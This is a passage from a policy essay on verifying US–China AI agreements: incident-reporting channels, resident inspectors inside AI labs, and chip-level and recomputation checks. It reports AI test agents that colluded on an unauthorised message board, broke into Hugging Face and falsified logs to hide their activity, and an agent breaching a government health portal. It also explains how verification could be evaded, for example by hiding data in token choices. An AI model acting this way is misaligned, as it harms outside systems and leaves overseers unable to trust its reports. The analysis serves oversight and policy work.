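China has the opposite problem. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, recently began requiring safety tests, traceable models and protections against loss of control. But it shares responsibility for AI with the industry ministry, the state planning commission, the science ministry and others, and China has no central agency devoted to AI safety. According to Lee and Hedlin, many of the people with the most technical experience work at private research institutes, which have no authority to inspect a company's internal records. Even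 if a Chinese company promptly reported an incident to one agency, the officials responsible for the channel might not hear of it for days. Lee and Hedlin suggest that the internet regulator set the reporting rules while technical bodies develop and check the safety tests.

Once a government has the facts about an incident, it needs a threshold for telling its rival. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what kind of notice each side would give. A low threshold would produce too many reports, since software companies deal with security problems all the time, and B's officials might stop reading them carefully. With a high threshold, the channel could go unused for years, and nobody would know whether it worked. Either way, A would apply the threshold to its own incidents and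 would be tempted to decide that an embarrassing one fell just short.

Next, somebody in A has to contact the right person in B. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times (*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*) that the two sides should designate points of contact, agree on how to classify incidents and set emergency procedures. The September sentences contain none of this. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks each country would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in its existing AI safety institution. A diplomat could pass on a message quickly but might not be able to answer questions about how the agent got into the hospital.

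The last step is B's reply. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The AI channel has no published rule that would prevent a repeat. Even a short reply would be useful, because B could tell A whether the agent was still active in the hospital's network. B might also want to know whether the attack was deliberate. The channel could easily copy the test-ban treaty's 48-hour deadline for answering such questions.

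### The Hugging Face break-in as a test case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish and download AI models. The US–China reporting channel did not exist yet, but the incident shows that its rules would be hard to write.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought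 the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test would score them.

Whether Washington should have told Beijing depends on the threshold for reporting. The table applies Bessent's proposal and the suggestions of three experts who spoke to VOA. The third expert, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, was describing when a message should go quickly to the two countries' leaders.

| Possible threshold | Did the break-in meet it? |
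|---|---|
| The incident could affect national security (Bessent) | Unclear, because nobody has defined this |
| An autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to internet resources in either country (Triolo) | Yes |
| The incident causes serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Probably not |
| The incident affects nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure (Sisson) | No |

Triolo's threshold seems the best of these for an early warning. Hundreds of agents had worked together to attack an outside company without anyone telling them to, and a rival government would want to know that this was possible before a similar group did real damage. But his threshold would also cover a single agent that got into one badly protected website, so it would need a test of scale. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal there. The threshold would exclude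 this incident because it happened in neither the United States nor China, even though it crossed a border and reached a government system.

It makes more sense to count the deadline from when a company has good reason to suspect its own system than from when the attack begins. Counted from the start of the attack, a 72-hour limit (an invented figure) would have expired on 14 July, six days before OpenAI knew that its agents were probably responsible. If OpenAI had then had one day to tell Washington, and Washington another to tell Beijing (also invented figures), the notice would have been due on 22 July. The attack had been public for almost a week by then, but Beijing would have learned who was behind it, and that it came from a test that had gone wrong and not an American government operation.

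Hugging Face could have told Washington about the attack earlier, so a good rule might ask for two messages to Beijing. In the first, around 16 July, Washington would have warned that unidentified attackers had broken into a platform Chinese developers also use. In the second, it would have named OpenAI's agents, given the dates, and said whether the agents were still running and whether they had reached any Chinese system or account. The second message should also have included a list of what OpenAI did not yet know. A full explanation could have followed later, since the public reports on the incident were not complete until 26 August.

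The notice would also have needed to warn that some of its evidence might be unreliable. The agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. If OpenAI had relied on those logs, Washington could have sent Beijing a false account in good faith, and Beijing might later have taken the mistake for a lie. The notice could have reduced this risk by saying which facts came from Hugging Face's records and which came only from the agents' own.

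The United States would have had to withhold some details. Describing the security holes that the agents used would have helped China protect its networks, but it would also have helped Chinese hackers attack American networks until somebody fixed the holes. Triolo told VOA that whether the channel lasted would depend on how it protected sensitive information.

### What the channel does not provide

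The channel gives neither country inspection rights, continuous data, verification or any say over deployment. In the 30-day example, B sees a hacking model's test scores a month before launch. Under the US–China channel, A would not have to tell B anything at that point, because a model that works as its developers intended is not an incident. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects would not fill this gap, since B could learn how A tests its models without learning any model's scores.

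If a year passes without a notice, B also can't tell whether there were no serious incidents, A's companies kept quiet, or A's government decided not to pass the reports on.

This problem is less severe when the damage reaches B. In the hospital example, B will see the damage anyway and may suspect an attack, so A has a strong reason to explain quickly what happened. When an accident stays inside A's laboratories, B sees nothing and A gains little by reporting it. The channel will therefore probably carry reports of some cross-border accidents but very few near misses, although hearing about a near miss might give B more time to prepare.

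### Whether the two sides will use it

The best argument for the channel is that it requires so little. Sun says it does not depend on strategic trust, only on both countries accepting that they are vulnerable to the same accidents, and that it could become the first US–China mechanism specifically for AI crises. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, but that dialogue could still help each government understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be content at first with the two sides discussing how each sees those risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

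Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore agrees that the channel would be easy to set up, but he doubts whether the two governments would use it effectively. He also notes that the plan leaves out the private sector. This is a serious omission, because companies will usually be the first to know about an incident. An American company might well hesitate to report one to Washington if it expected the details to reach Beijing and its Chinese competitors.

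Trump, who refuses to slow American AI development, has given another reason to doubt the channel. The day after the summit, he told reporters, "I'm not looking to open it up," explaining that a country in the lead doesn't share. He could still approve a short warning about a runaway agent. But if American officials take his remark to mean they should reveal as little as possible, they will probably use the channel only when China is about to find out about an incident anyway.

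## Human inspectors with read-only access to AI companies

The incident channel lets each government choose what its rival learns. Whole-lab inspection would remove most of that choice by putting foreign inspectors inside AI companies and letting them read almost everything. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary of 5 August, proposed such inspection to check that the United States and China were both keeping to an agreed slowdown. A week earlier, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had urged the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The commentary argues that human inspectors could do the job now, in response to sceptics who say a slowdown would have to wait for years of research on tamper-proof monitoring devices.

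### How whole-lab inspection would work

The United States and China would each send inspectors to the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would work beside employees in laboratories and data centres, where they could examine the hardware and ask people what they were doing. They could also read, but not change, the company's internal messages, work logs, code and compute records. The article does not include model weights in its list of what inspectors could read.

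According to the article, giving inspectors read-only access would take little new equipment. Most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments and of the jobs they run on their chips. A company would mainly have to give the inspectors permission to read these records. Since no team could read them all, the inspectors might direct the company's own AI agents, or outside AI systems they trust, to search for possible violations, which a person would then review.

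Suppose an AI reader finds a job that ran on 5,000 chips for nine days and belongs to no declared project (the numbers are invented). An inspector could read the job's code, look up the messages of the engineer who submitted it, question her, and visit the data centre. The article doesn't specify what would happen if her explanation made no sense, including whom the inspectors would tell, how long the company would have to answer, or who would decide whether it had broken the agreement. The test-ban treaty's procedure could fill this gap. Under that treaty, inspectors report facts, governments ask each other for clarification under a deadline, and a political body judges whether a state has complied.

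Rivals have accepted resident inspectors before. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked every departing truck for banned missiles, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (Uppsala University, 2026). Inspections at an AI company would be more intrusive, because inspectors would read employees' mail rather than look for a large object at a factory gate.

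### Observing and gatekeeping

The article says inspectors would see as much as a chief information security officer, the executive who protects a company's computer systems, but wouldn't have an operator's powers. This is mostly right for reading records, because someone with a read-only account can't start a training run or delete a model. The main exception is passwords, which sometimes appear in messages and code. The company would have to remove them before giving inspectors access.

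But the article also gives the inspectors jobs that require more than read-only access. They would limit how long AI agents may work by themselves and prevent AIs from starting training runs or authorising deployments. They could also forbid the deployment of a model that had become too capable during post-training, the later stage of training that refines its skills and behaviour. To do this, they would need either a technical means of blocking the company or the legal authority to stop it. Either would give a rival government a veto if the inspectors worked for it.

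The table separates the two kinds of task.

| Task in the article | Kind of task | What a pure observer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the jobs that use the most compute | Observing | The same |
| Track how much compute goes to running models internally | Observing | The same |
| Check that a data centre can run models but not train them | Observing | The same |
| Make sure that kill switches work | Observing, if the host holds the switch | Watch the host's staff test it |
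| Limit how long agents work by themselves | Gatekeeping | Record how long they work |
| Prevent AIs from starting training runs or authorising deployments | Gatekeeping | Report whether a person approved each one |
| Disallow a deployment after a large gain in capability | Gatekeeping | Report the gain before the launch |

The ban on AIs authorising deployments does not by itself give a rival state a veto, because a human employee could still approve the same launch. It becomes a problem only if foreign inspectors enforce it themselves, since they would need control over the company's systems to do so.

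Whole-lab inspection without gatekeeping would fit the 30-day example quite easily. B's inspectors would work inside A's company. They could read, ask questions and take notes, but would not hold passwords or sign approvals. They could check whether A had tested the same model it was about to launch, and whether the company was already using it internally. If they had not finished by day 30, A could launch anyway.

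A could still have its own regulator with the power to block deployment. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft, according to The Decoder. B's inspectors could observe such an agency without having a say in its decisions.

Inspectors in this version could not enforce the slowdown that the article wanted. If B's inspectors saw a reckless project, they could only tell their government. But they would learn much more than B learns from test scores. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst accidents could happen while a company is using a model internally, long before releasing it, and that the danger often depends on whether the company's own monitoring works. Apollo,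 which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, thinks that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

### Evaluators and regulators at home

American AI companies have begun to admit outside evaluators, but only ones they choose. In September 2026, Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic with employee-like access, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.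 Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access.

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. On 16 November, it announced agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside the company. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from the evaluators to protect security or intellectual property, and it chooses which employees they can talk to. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale,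 complained that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but judged that it did not meet Altman's promise.

Even generous access can leave an evaluator unsure. In a separate project, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times.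 A rival's inspectors would have to answer similar questions with much less help from their host.

Chinese regulators have legal powers that METR and Apollo lack. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that they can inspect a company's training data and algorithms, and that some security assessments and filings may come before a launch. This lets regulators act as gatekeepers. But the binding rules apply when a company offers an AI service to the public in mainland China, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally, and Zhao thinks publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as offering a service either. The rules also don't give outside evaluators ongoing access to the laboratory during a model's development. China's newest safety framework lists models deceiving evaluators or escaping from test environments as dangers, but it is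 only guidance.

Neither the US nor China could simply open its existing inspection system to the other. METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and the US government has no comparable position to offer a Chinese inspector. The Chinese government has the authority to examine its companies, but it would have to set up the permanent presence inside them that whole-lab inspection requires.

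### When the inspector answers to a rival government

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the published version of the study to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said a full explanation could give others a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

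Redaction protects Anthropic because METR can read the evidence and keep it confidential. It would be useless against a Chinese inspector, since the damage would be done as soon as he read the file. Whole-lab inspection would also show him more than METR sees, because the code he was allowed to read would include the architecture that Anthropic withholds from METR.

The companies' other precautions would not work much better. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worry that embedded evaluators could carry secrets to competitors, and that negotiators have discussed barring an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. This rule would not address the risk from a state inspector, who could work at one American company for his whole career and still report every week to a government that wants its own companies to win.

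A foreign inspector would have one clear advantage over METR and Apollo, because the company would not have picked him. Critics of the American programmes worry that companies pick their own inspectors. But he would have a different bias. Much of the evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and a government that already suspects its rival will tend to choose the most alarming one. That government could also keep his report secret or leak only the worst parts, whereas METR publishes its conclusions and the limits on its access.

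Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* compared 99 inspection arrangements from treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. Inspectors from international institutions typically had broader access to whole areas, while inspectors the parties sent to each other focused on examining particular items in depth. Inspecting a whole AI lab would require rivals to grant both broad and in-depth access at once. Rivals might find an international inspectorate easier to accept, like the roughly 100 civil servants who check compliance with the chemical weapons ban. It would need staff who understand the most advanced AI and whom both Washington and Beijing trust, and there may be very few such people.

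### Interviews and whistleblowing

Company logs might show that a training run stopped after six hours, but not why. In an interview, the engineer in charge might explain that some chips overheated, or that the model had started hiding its reasoning and her manager told her not to write this down. Interviews can also reveal employees' doubts. Von Arx adds that employees can point out what an evaluator has failed to ask about. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it relied on interviews with key employees, as well as internal documents and written answers.

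Interviewees can lie, forget or repeat what a lawyer told them to say. Inspectors can reduce this problem by interviewing two engineers separately and checking their answers against each other and against the records. Keeping a false story consistent across both interviews and the records is harder than falsifying one log.

OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo shows how easily a company can weaken interviews. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This restriction on publishing is a sensible protection against rumours. But if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, it has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which makes it very hard for a worried employee to speak in confidence.

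Whistleblowers are employees who report wrongdoing on their own initiative, and they are protected if their employer may not punish them for it. They are most valuable when the inspectors don't know there is anything to ask about. A whistleblower might tell inspectors about a building missing from the declared list, or an order to keep a project off the usual systems. A secret project large enough to matter would need many engineers, any one of whom could expose it.

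Few people will talk to inspectors if they expect to lose their jobs for it. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputed this account, but fear of dismissal can keep employees quiet whoever is right.

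The risks would be far greater if the evaluator worked for a rival state. An engineer who told foreign inspectors about a hidden project could be prosecuted as a spy in either country, so both would have to exempt reports on agreed subjects from their secrecy laws. The engineer could instead report to an office in her own government that had to forward the message to the inspectors within, say, three days. This would be safer for her, but it would fail in the most important case, when her own government is hiding the project.

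### Spies, overload and staged compliance

Inspectors could recruit spies as well as spy themselves. After months of working beside A's engineers, B's inspectors would know who was unhappy, who was in debt, and who had access to the most valuable systems. The usual precaution is an escort, and negotiators at the American companies have discussed having employees watch the embedded evaluators as they work. However, METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, because people speak less freely in front of their employer. A's security service would see a private conversation between an engineer and a Chinese official as what it exists to prevent. As a compromise, citizens of other countries could conduct the private interviews, much as the test-ban treaty keeps nationals of the accusing state off the inspection team.

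Another objection is that a few people can't review work as fast as AI systems produce it. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's team, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. The Hugging Face investigation supports him. Three researchers had six days on site to study an incident in which AI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If each read one item a minute, eight hours a day, they would have needed about 49 working days to read everything.

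They gave much of the reading to AI agents, as inspectors of a whole lab would, and warned in their report that these agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong or overconfident, or missed key details. Checking a sample by hand is of limited help. If the AI readers overlooked 20 important messages out of 70,000 (an invented number), inspectors who then read 1,000 messages at random would have only about a 25% chance of finding any of the 20.

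It also matters whose AI reads the records. If the inspectors use the company's own agents, the company could influence what the agents find. If they bring their own, the company has to let a rival state's AI system search its records. A third option would be to use a model that both sides had examined, running on an isolated computer, but neither side could be sure of having found every hidden flaw in the model.

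A company could also fake compliance by keeping the inspected offices free of violations while its best researchers worked elsewhere, or by moving sensitive conversations off the systems inspectors could read. Resident inspectors make this harder than visiting ones do, because the company has to keep up the deception every day, and six months without logs from a brilliantengineer would itself be suspicious. But inspectors can't watch a building they don't know about. To address this, the article proposes counting chips by comparing manufacturers' production and sales records with the compute at declared sites, using satellite images and electricity data as a further check. Whole-lab inspection therefore depends on separate technical monitoring to show that the inspectors are in the right buildings.

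Finally, the companies have legal rights. In the United States, embedded evaluators currently work under contracts, which a company can refuse if it dislikes the terms. Inspections under a treaty would need either the companies' consent or a law compelling them to admit inspectors. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that a business could turn away federal workplace-safety inspectors who had no warrant, though it left room for exceptions in closely regulated industries. AI development is hardly a closely regulated industry today, and a court would probably scrutinize inspectors working for the Chinese government even more closely.

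A right to read all of a company's messages would also cover its lawyers' advice, its customers' data and its unpublished financial results. The first two are off limits even to METR. Congress could write similar exceptions into a law on foreign inspection, but a dishonest company could use each one to hide things.

### Do the secrets leak anyway?

The article responds to the espionage objection by arguing that AI companies' secrets are so easy for states to steal that inspectors would make little difference. Employees move between companies, publish their research and describe breakthroughs on Slack. Foreign governments can bribe or coerce insiders, break into networks, or plant spyware in equipment before a company buys it.

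This is a fair point about single ideas, which can leave a company in one person's head, but it is less convincing about everything else. A thief gets fragments, can't be sure they are genuine, and may lose access at any time, while an inspector would get a complete and continuous record and could ask the engineers to explain anything unclear. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, so it evidently thinks it still has secrets worth keeping. Chinese intelligence may already have them, but the redactions suggest that they are not common knowledge.

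The argument also slightly weakens the case for inspection. If B's spies can read A's internal messages, B already knows a good deal about whether A is keeping its promises. Inspectors would still be useful because B could cite their findings openly without exposing a spy, but they would add less than the article suggests.

The reply also relies on the slowdown. If both countries have agreed to limit training, a stolen method is worth less because neither can use it to race ahead. Without gatekeeping or limits, B could read about A's best new training method and start using it almost immediately. Taking away the inspectors' power to stop a deployment therefore protects A's freedom to decide but makes A's secrets more valuable to B. This gives A good reason to restrict what B can see, perhaps to compute records, test results and interviews on agreed subjects, and to keep its code and most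 of its messages closed.

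## Monitoring devices and recomputation in data centres

State A may be willing to prove certain facts about its AI work to State B without letting B's inspectors read its code and messages. Machines could provide some of this proof. A power meter can record how hard a data centre is working, and a trusted computer can repeat one of A's calculations and report only whether the result matched A's. But much of this equipment has only been proposed, and some of it would let B stop A's chips as well as monitor them.

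### Six layers of verification

In a working paper for the US think tank RAND, Baker and colleagues sorted the options into six layers. Each layer is a set of methods that could check compliance on its own if fully built, so a state that evaded one layer would still have to evade the others.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log and sign what they run | Attackers have broken such features, and B may not trust the chipmaker |
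| Network taps | Separate devices record data moving between machines | Hard to fit close to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Meters record physical signs such as power use, and trusted chips repeat some of the declared work | Imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Some people lie well |
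| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and satellites | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

B has to use the layers together to answer four questions: whether A described its declared work truthfully, whether that work follows the agreed rules, whether A used its declared data centres for anything else, and whether A has data centres it never declared. If A cheats, it will exploit the question B is worst at answering, so B can't be more confident in the whole arrangement than in its answer to that question. Meters, taps and resident inspectors don't help with a data centre that B doesn't know about.

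The framework covers work that uses thousands of AI chips for months, such as training a leading model from scratch. A short round of extra training that gives an existing model a new skill could easily fall below that threshold.

### Features built into chips

An AI chip could provide evidence of what it has run. With a feature called secure boot, the chip starts only if its basic software carries an approved digital signature. That software can log what the chip runs, and the chip can sign the log with a secret key that its owner can't read. The signed statement, called an attestation, might show that the chip trained a particular model on particular data. A related feature, Confidential Computing, made possible the demonstration by OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which each party kept its data private. Nvidia and Huawei have both built or announced versions of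 Confidential Computing, so neither the US nor China would have to develop it from scratch.

Features built into a chip give the closest view of its work, since every other method has to infer that work from outside. But B would have to trust a signature from the machine it suspects, in a building that A controls. Baker and colleagues call the track record of such features mixed at best. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found during 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind.

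Engineers often can't fix a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Washington would presumably also worry that Huawei had left a way to forge the logs, and Beijing would worry about the same thing with Nvidia. Neither could easily rule it out.

### Devices attached to chips

Separate devices avoid some of these problems. The two sides can design them purely for security, buy the parts from suppliers they trust, and fit them to chips that are already in use. But B then has to infer what a chip is doing from indirect evidence.

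A network tap records data passing along a cable, and what it captures depends on where it is placed. A tap beside an individual chip would capture nearly everything, but the links there carry terabytes per second, and some are proprietary or share a package with the chip. Links between servers carry roughly 100 gigabytes per second and are easier to modify, though they reveal less. One tap on such a link would still fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it would have to keep a random sample or a short fingerprint of the data. A tap where the data centre connects to the outside world misses everything that stays inside. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, argues that engineers could adapt taps to any AI data centre and add them at several of these levels without waiting for a new generation of chips.

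Analog sensors measure physical signs such as power draw, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. B would use them to check whether A's declared work accounts for everything the chips did. In an invented example, 10,000 chips run for a day, or 240,000 chip-hours, but A's declared work should have taken only 228,000. The remaining 12,000 chip-hours, or 5%, need an explanation.

The difficulty is knowing how long the work should have taken. Depending on the task and the software, an AI chip may perform from under 1% to around 90% of the calculations it could theoretically do. If A's engineers find a faster method than B thinks possible, they can use the time saved for something else. But if B assumes that A always works as efficiently as it can, an honest company with inefficient code will appear to be hiding something.

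Measuring each chip more finely could reduce the error. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) examines the electric current that feeds a chip. It cites recordings from Nvidia's H200 chips that include training hidden inside periods declared as ordinary service to users. Fitting a sensor to every data-centre chip would mean making and installing millions of devices. Using one sensor per rack of servers would be much cheaper but considerably less accurate.

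### One check from start to finish

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a tap for the edge of a data centre. Its output could feed the kind of neutral data centre, overseen by both sides, that Harack describes. In the 30-day example, suppose that A has launched its model and B wants to know whether it is the model A tested a month earlier. The check could go like this:

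1. On the day of the tests, A's company computes a hash of the model's weights and gives it to B. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, but B can't use the hash to reconstruct the file.
2. After the launch, the company keeps a record of each job its chips do, including the input, the output, the version of the model and the software settings.
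3. As an answer leaves the building, the tap computes a hash of it and sends only that hash to B. A simple optical part splits the light on this line and gives A a copy, so A can check that nothing except hashes goes out.
4. B picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the records behind them. A delivers those records and the model's weights to the neutral data centre.
5. A computer there confirms that the records and the weights match the hashes B already holds. It then runs the model on the same input and compares the new answer with the recorded one.
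6. B receives one word for each record, "pass" or "fail".

A has to commit to its records before it knows which ones B will choose, so it can't fake a convincing record after B has chosen. The test scores also come from running the model, so B could have a sample of the test answers recomputed in the same way. This would show that the model in use is the one that produced the scores.

A and B both have to trust the computer that repeats the work. Baker and colleagues suggest dividing control of the room. B supplies the machines and guards them against tampering, while A controls the wires, the doors and the people leaving, so that only the agreed result gets out. Scher called mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

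The tap is less demanding because it needs no processor that both sides trust. This is an advantage, since a 2026 survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues found no single technique that could reliably show a chip to be free of sabotage by a highly capable adversary. The tap also has to stop A from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work, which A could hide in the timing of its messages or in the technical labels attached to them. It therefore releases data on a fixed schedule and overwrites the labels with random numbers. Each side contributes to these numbers and commits to its contribution before seeing the other's, so neither can choose them.

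The design covers a data centre that answers users' requests. Training is harder to check, because a run can go on for weeks with little data entering or leaving the building. B could ask for the stretch of training between two saved versions of the model and have the trusted computer repeat it. But A might join stretches from different training runs into one false history. Only the joins would be wrong, and a random sample would probably miss them, so B would also need a test that takes little enough computation to run on every stretch. A might also write "training" code that copies in weights it had prepared earlier.

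Researchers have proposed defences, such as making A train on its data in a random order that it didn't choose, but have tested them only a little. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang are optimistic about a cryptographic solution but write that no technical tool for verifying training exists yet, which leaves rules about training compute dependent on what developers report.

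### Why honest results differ

B can't demand an identical answer every time, because the same model may answer the same question differently even when nobody has cheated. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. AI chips may add in a different order depending on the hardware, the software and how many requests they are handling. These differences are tiny, but one of them can change which word the model chooses, and every later word depends on that choice. In one experiment, 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the software always took the model's top-scoring word.

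Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a way to allow for this. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible token a score, ℓ. The software then adds random noise, g, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, T, and picks the token with the highest total:

z = ℓ + T × g

The noise comes from a starting number called a seed. If A records the seed, the trusted computer can recreate exactly the same noise, so any disagreement about a token must come from the scores. DiFR measures how serious the disagreement is:

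gap = z of the token the trusted computer picks − z of the token A reported

The gap is zero when the two tokens are the same. Suppose the two highest totals were 9.02 and 9.01, and A reported the runner-up. The gap would be 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. A gap of five would be hard to explain innocently. One token is weak evidence either way, so the method caps extreme gaps, averages them over many tokens, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold set using honest runs.

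Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three openly available models with roughly 8 to 30 billion parameters. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. When they substituted a compressed copy of the model, which takes less computation to run, DiFR distinguished the altered runs from the unaltered ones within 300 tokens, scoring above 0.999 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A subtler change, which stored some of the model's working memory less precisely, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The check also takes fairly little computation, because a computer can process a finished answer three to five times faster than it can write one.

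The method did worse when the honest runs came from several kinds of chip. For the largest of the three models, DiFR's standard version could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 when both sides used the same hardware and software, but not when the honest runs came from mixed chips. This would be a problem for the United States and China, since a trusted computer with American chips would be a poor match for a data centre full of Huawei chips. Either B would have to obtain the same chips as A, and worry about what A's suppliers had put in them, or both sides would have to tolerate larger differences between the original and recomputed results.

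A second version of DiFR needs only two tokens to detect the compressed model. It compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, which A would have to save as the model runs. A purely cryptographic check would be stricter still, but much too slow. One system took about 44 minutes to prove that a model with 7 billion parameters had computed a single token correctly.

DiFR is mainly meant for customers who want to know whether a provider is running the model they paid for. It was tested against deliberate errors and one simple trick, but a government with years to prepare would try much harder. Any tolerance for honest differences also lets a cheat hide information in the choice of tokens. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cheat could hide about 0.1 bits per token. In a data centre with 200,000 chips running at full capacity, that could add up to 40 megabits per second,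 enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

The best remedy would be to remove the differences. If A keeps the hardware and software fixed and uses methods that always add in the same order, the trusted computer can reject any result that does not match exactly. The Chinese company DeepSeek published software of this kind with its V4 model in April 2026, apparently with little loss of speed.

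### How many records to check

B needs to recompute only a random sample of A's recorded segments, where a segment is a batch of answers or a short stretch of training. If 1% of the segments are false and B checks 300, its chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. That chance is almost the same whether the data centre has recorded a million segments or a billion.

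As with New START's missile inspections, rarer cheating is much harder to catch. If only 0.1% of segments are false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would raise this to 96%. B could also reach about 95% by running 300 checks a day for ten days, if A kept cheating at the same rate.

The calculation assumes that B chooses segments at random and that A can't predict the choice. It also assumes that every job is logged. If A's chips do unlogged work, B can't find it by sampling the log, so B would also need power meters. Finally, the calculation assumes that recomputation always exposes a false segment. If it succeeds only half the time, the chance of catching A with 300 checks falls from 95% to about 78%.

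The share of false segments can also be a poor guide to how much harm they do. If each segment stands for the same amount of computing, 1% of a data centre with 100,000 chips is equivalent to 1,000 chips working full time. Or A might need to hide only one segment, in which it gave the model a dangerous new skill. If the log holds a million segments, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding that one.

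False alarms also accumulate over many checks. If each check of an honest segment has a 1% chance of failing by accident, an honest operator has about a 95% chance of at least one failure in 300 checks. B therefore shouldn't treat a single "fail" as proof of cheating. It could ask the neutral data centre to repeat the check with many more tokens, and ask A for an explanation only if the failure persists.

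### Pilots in 2026

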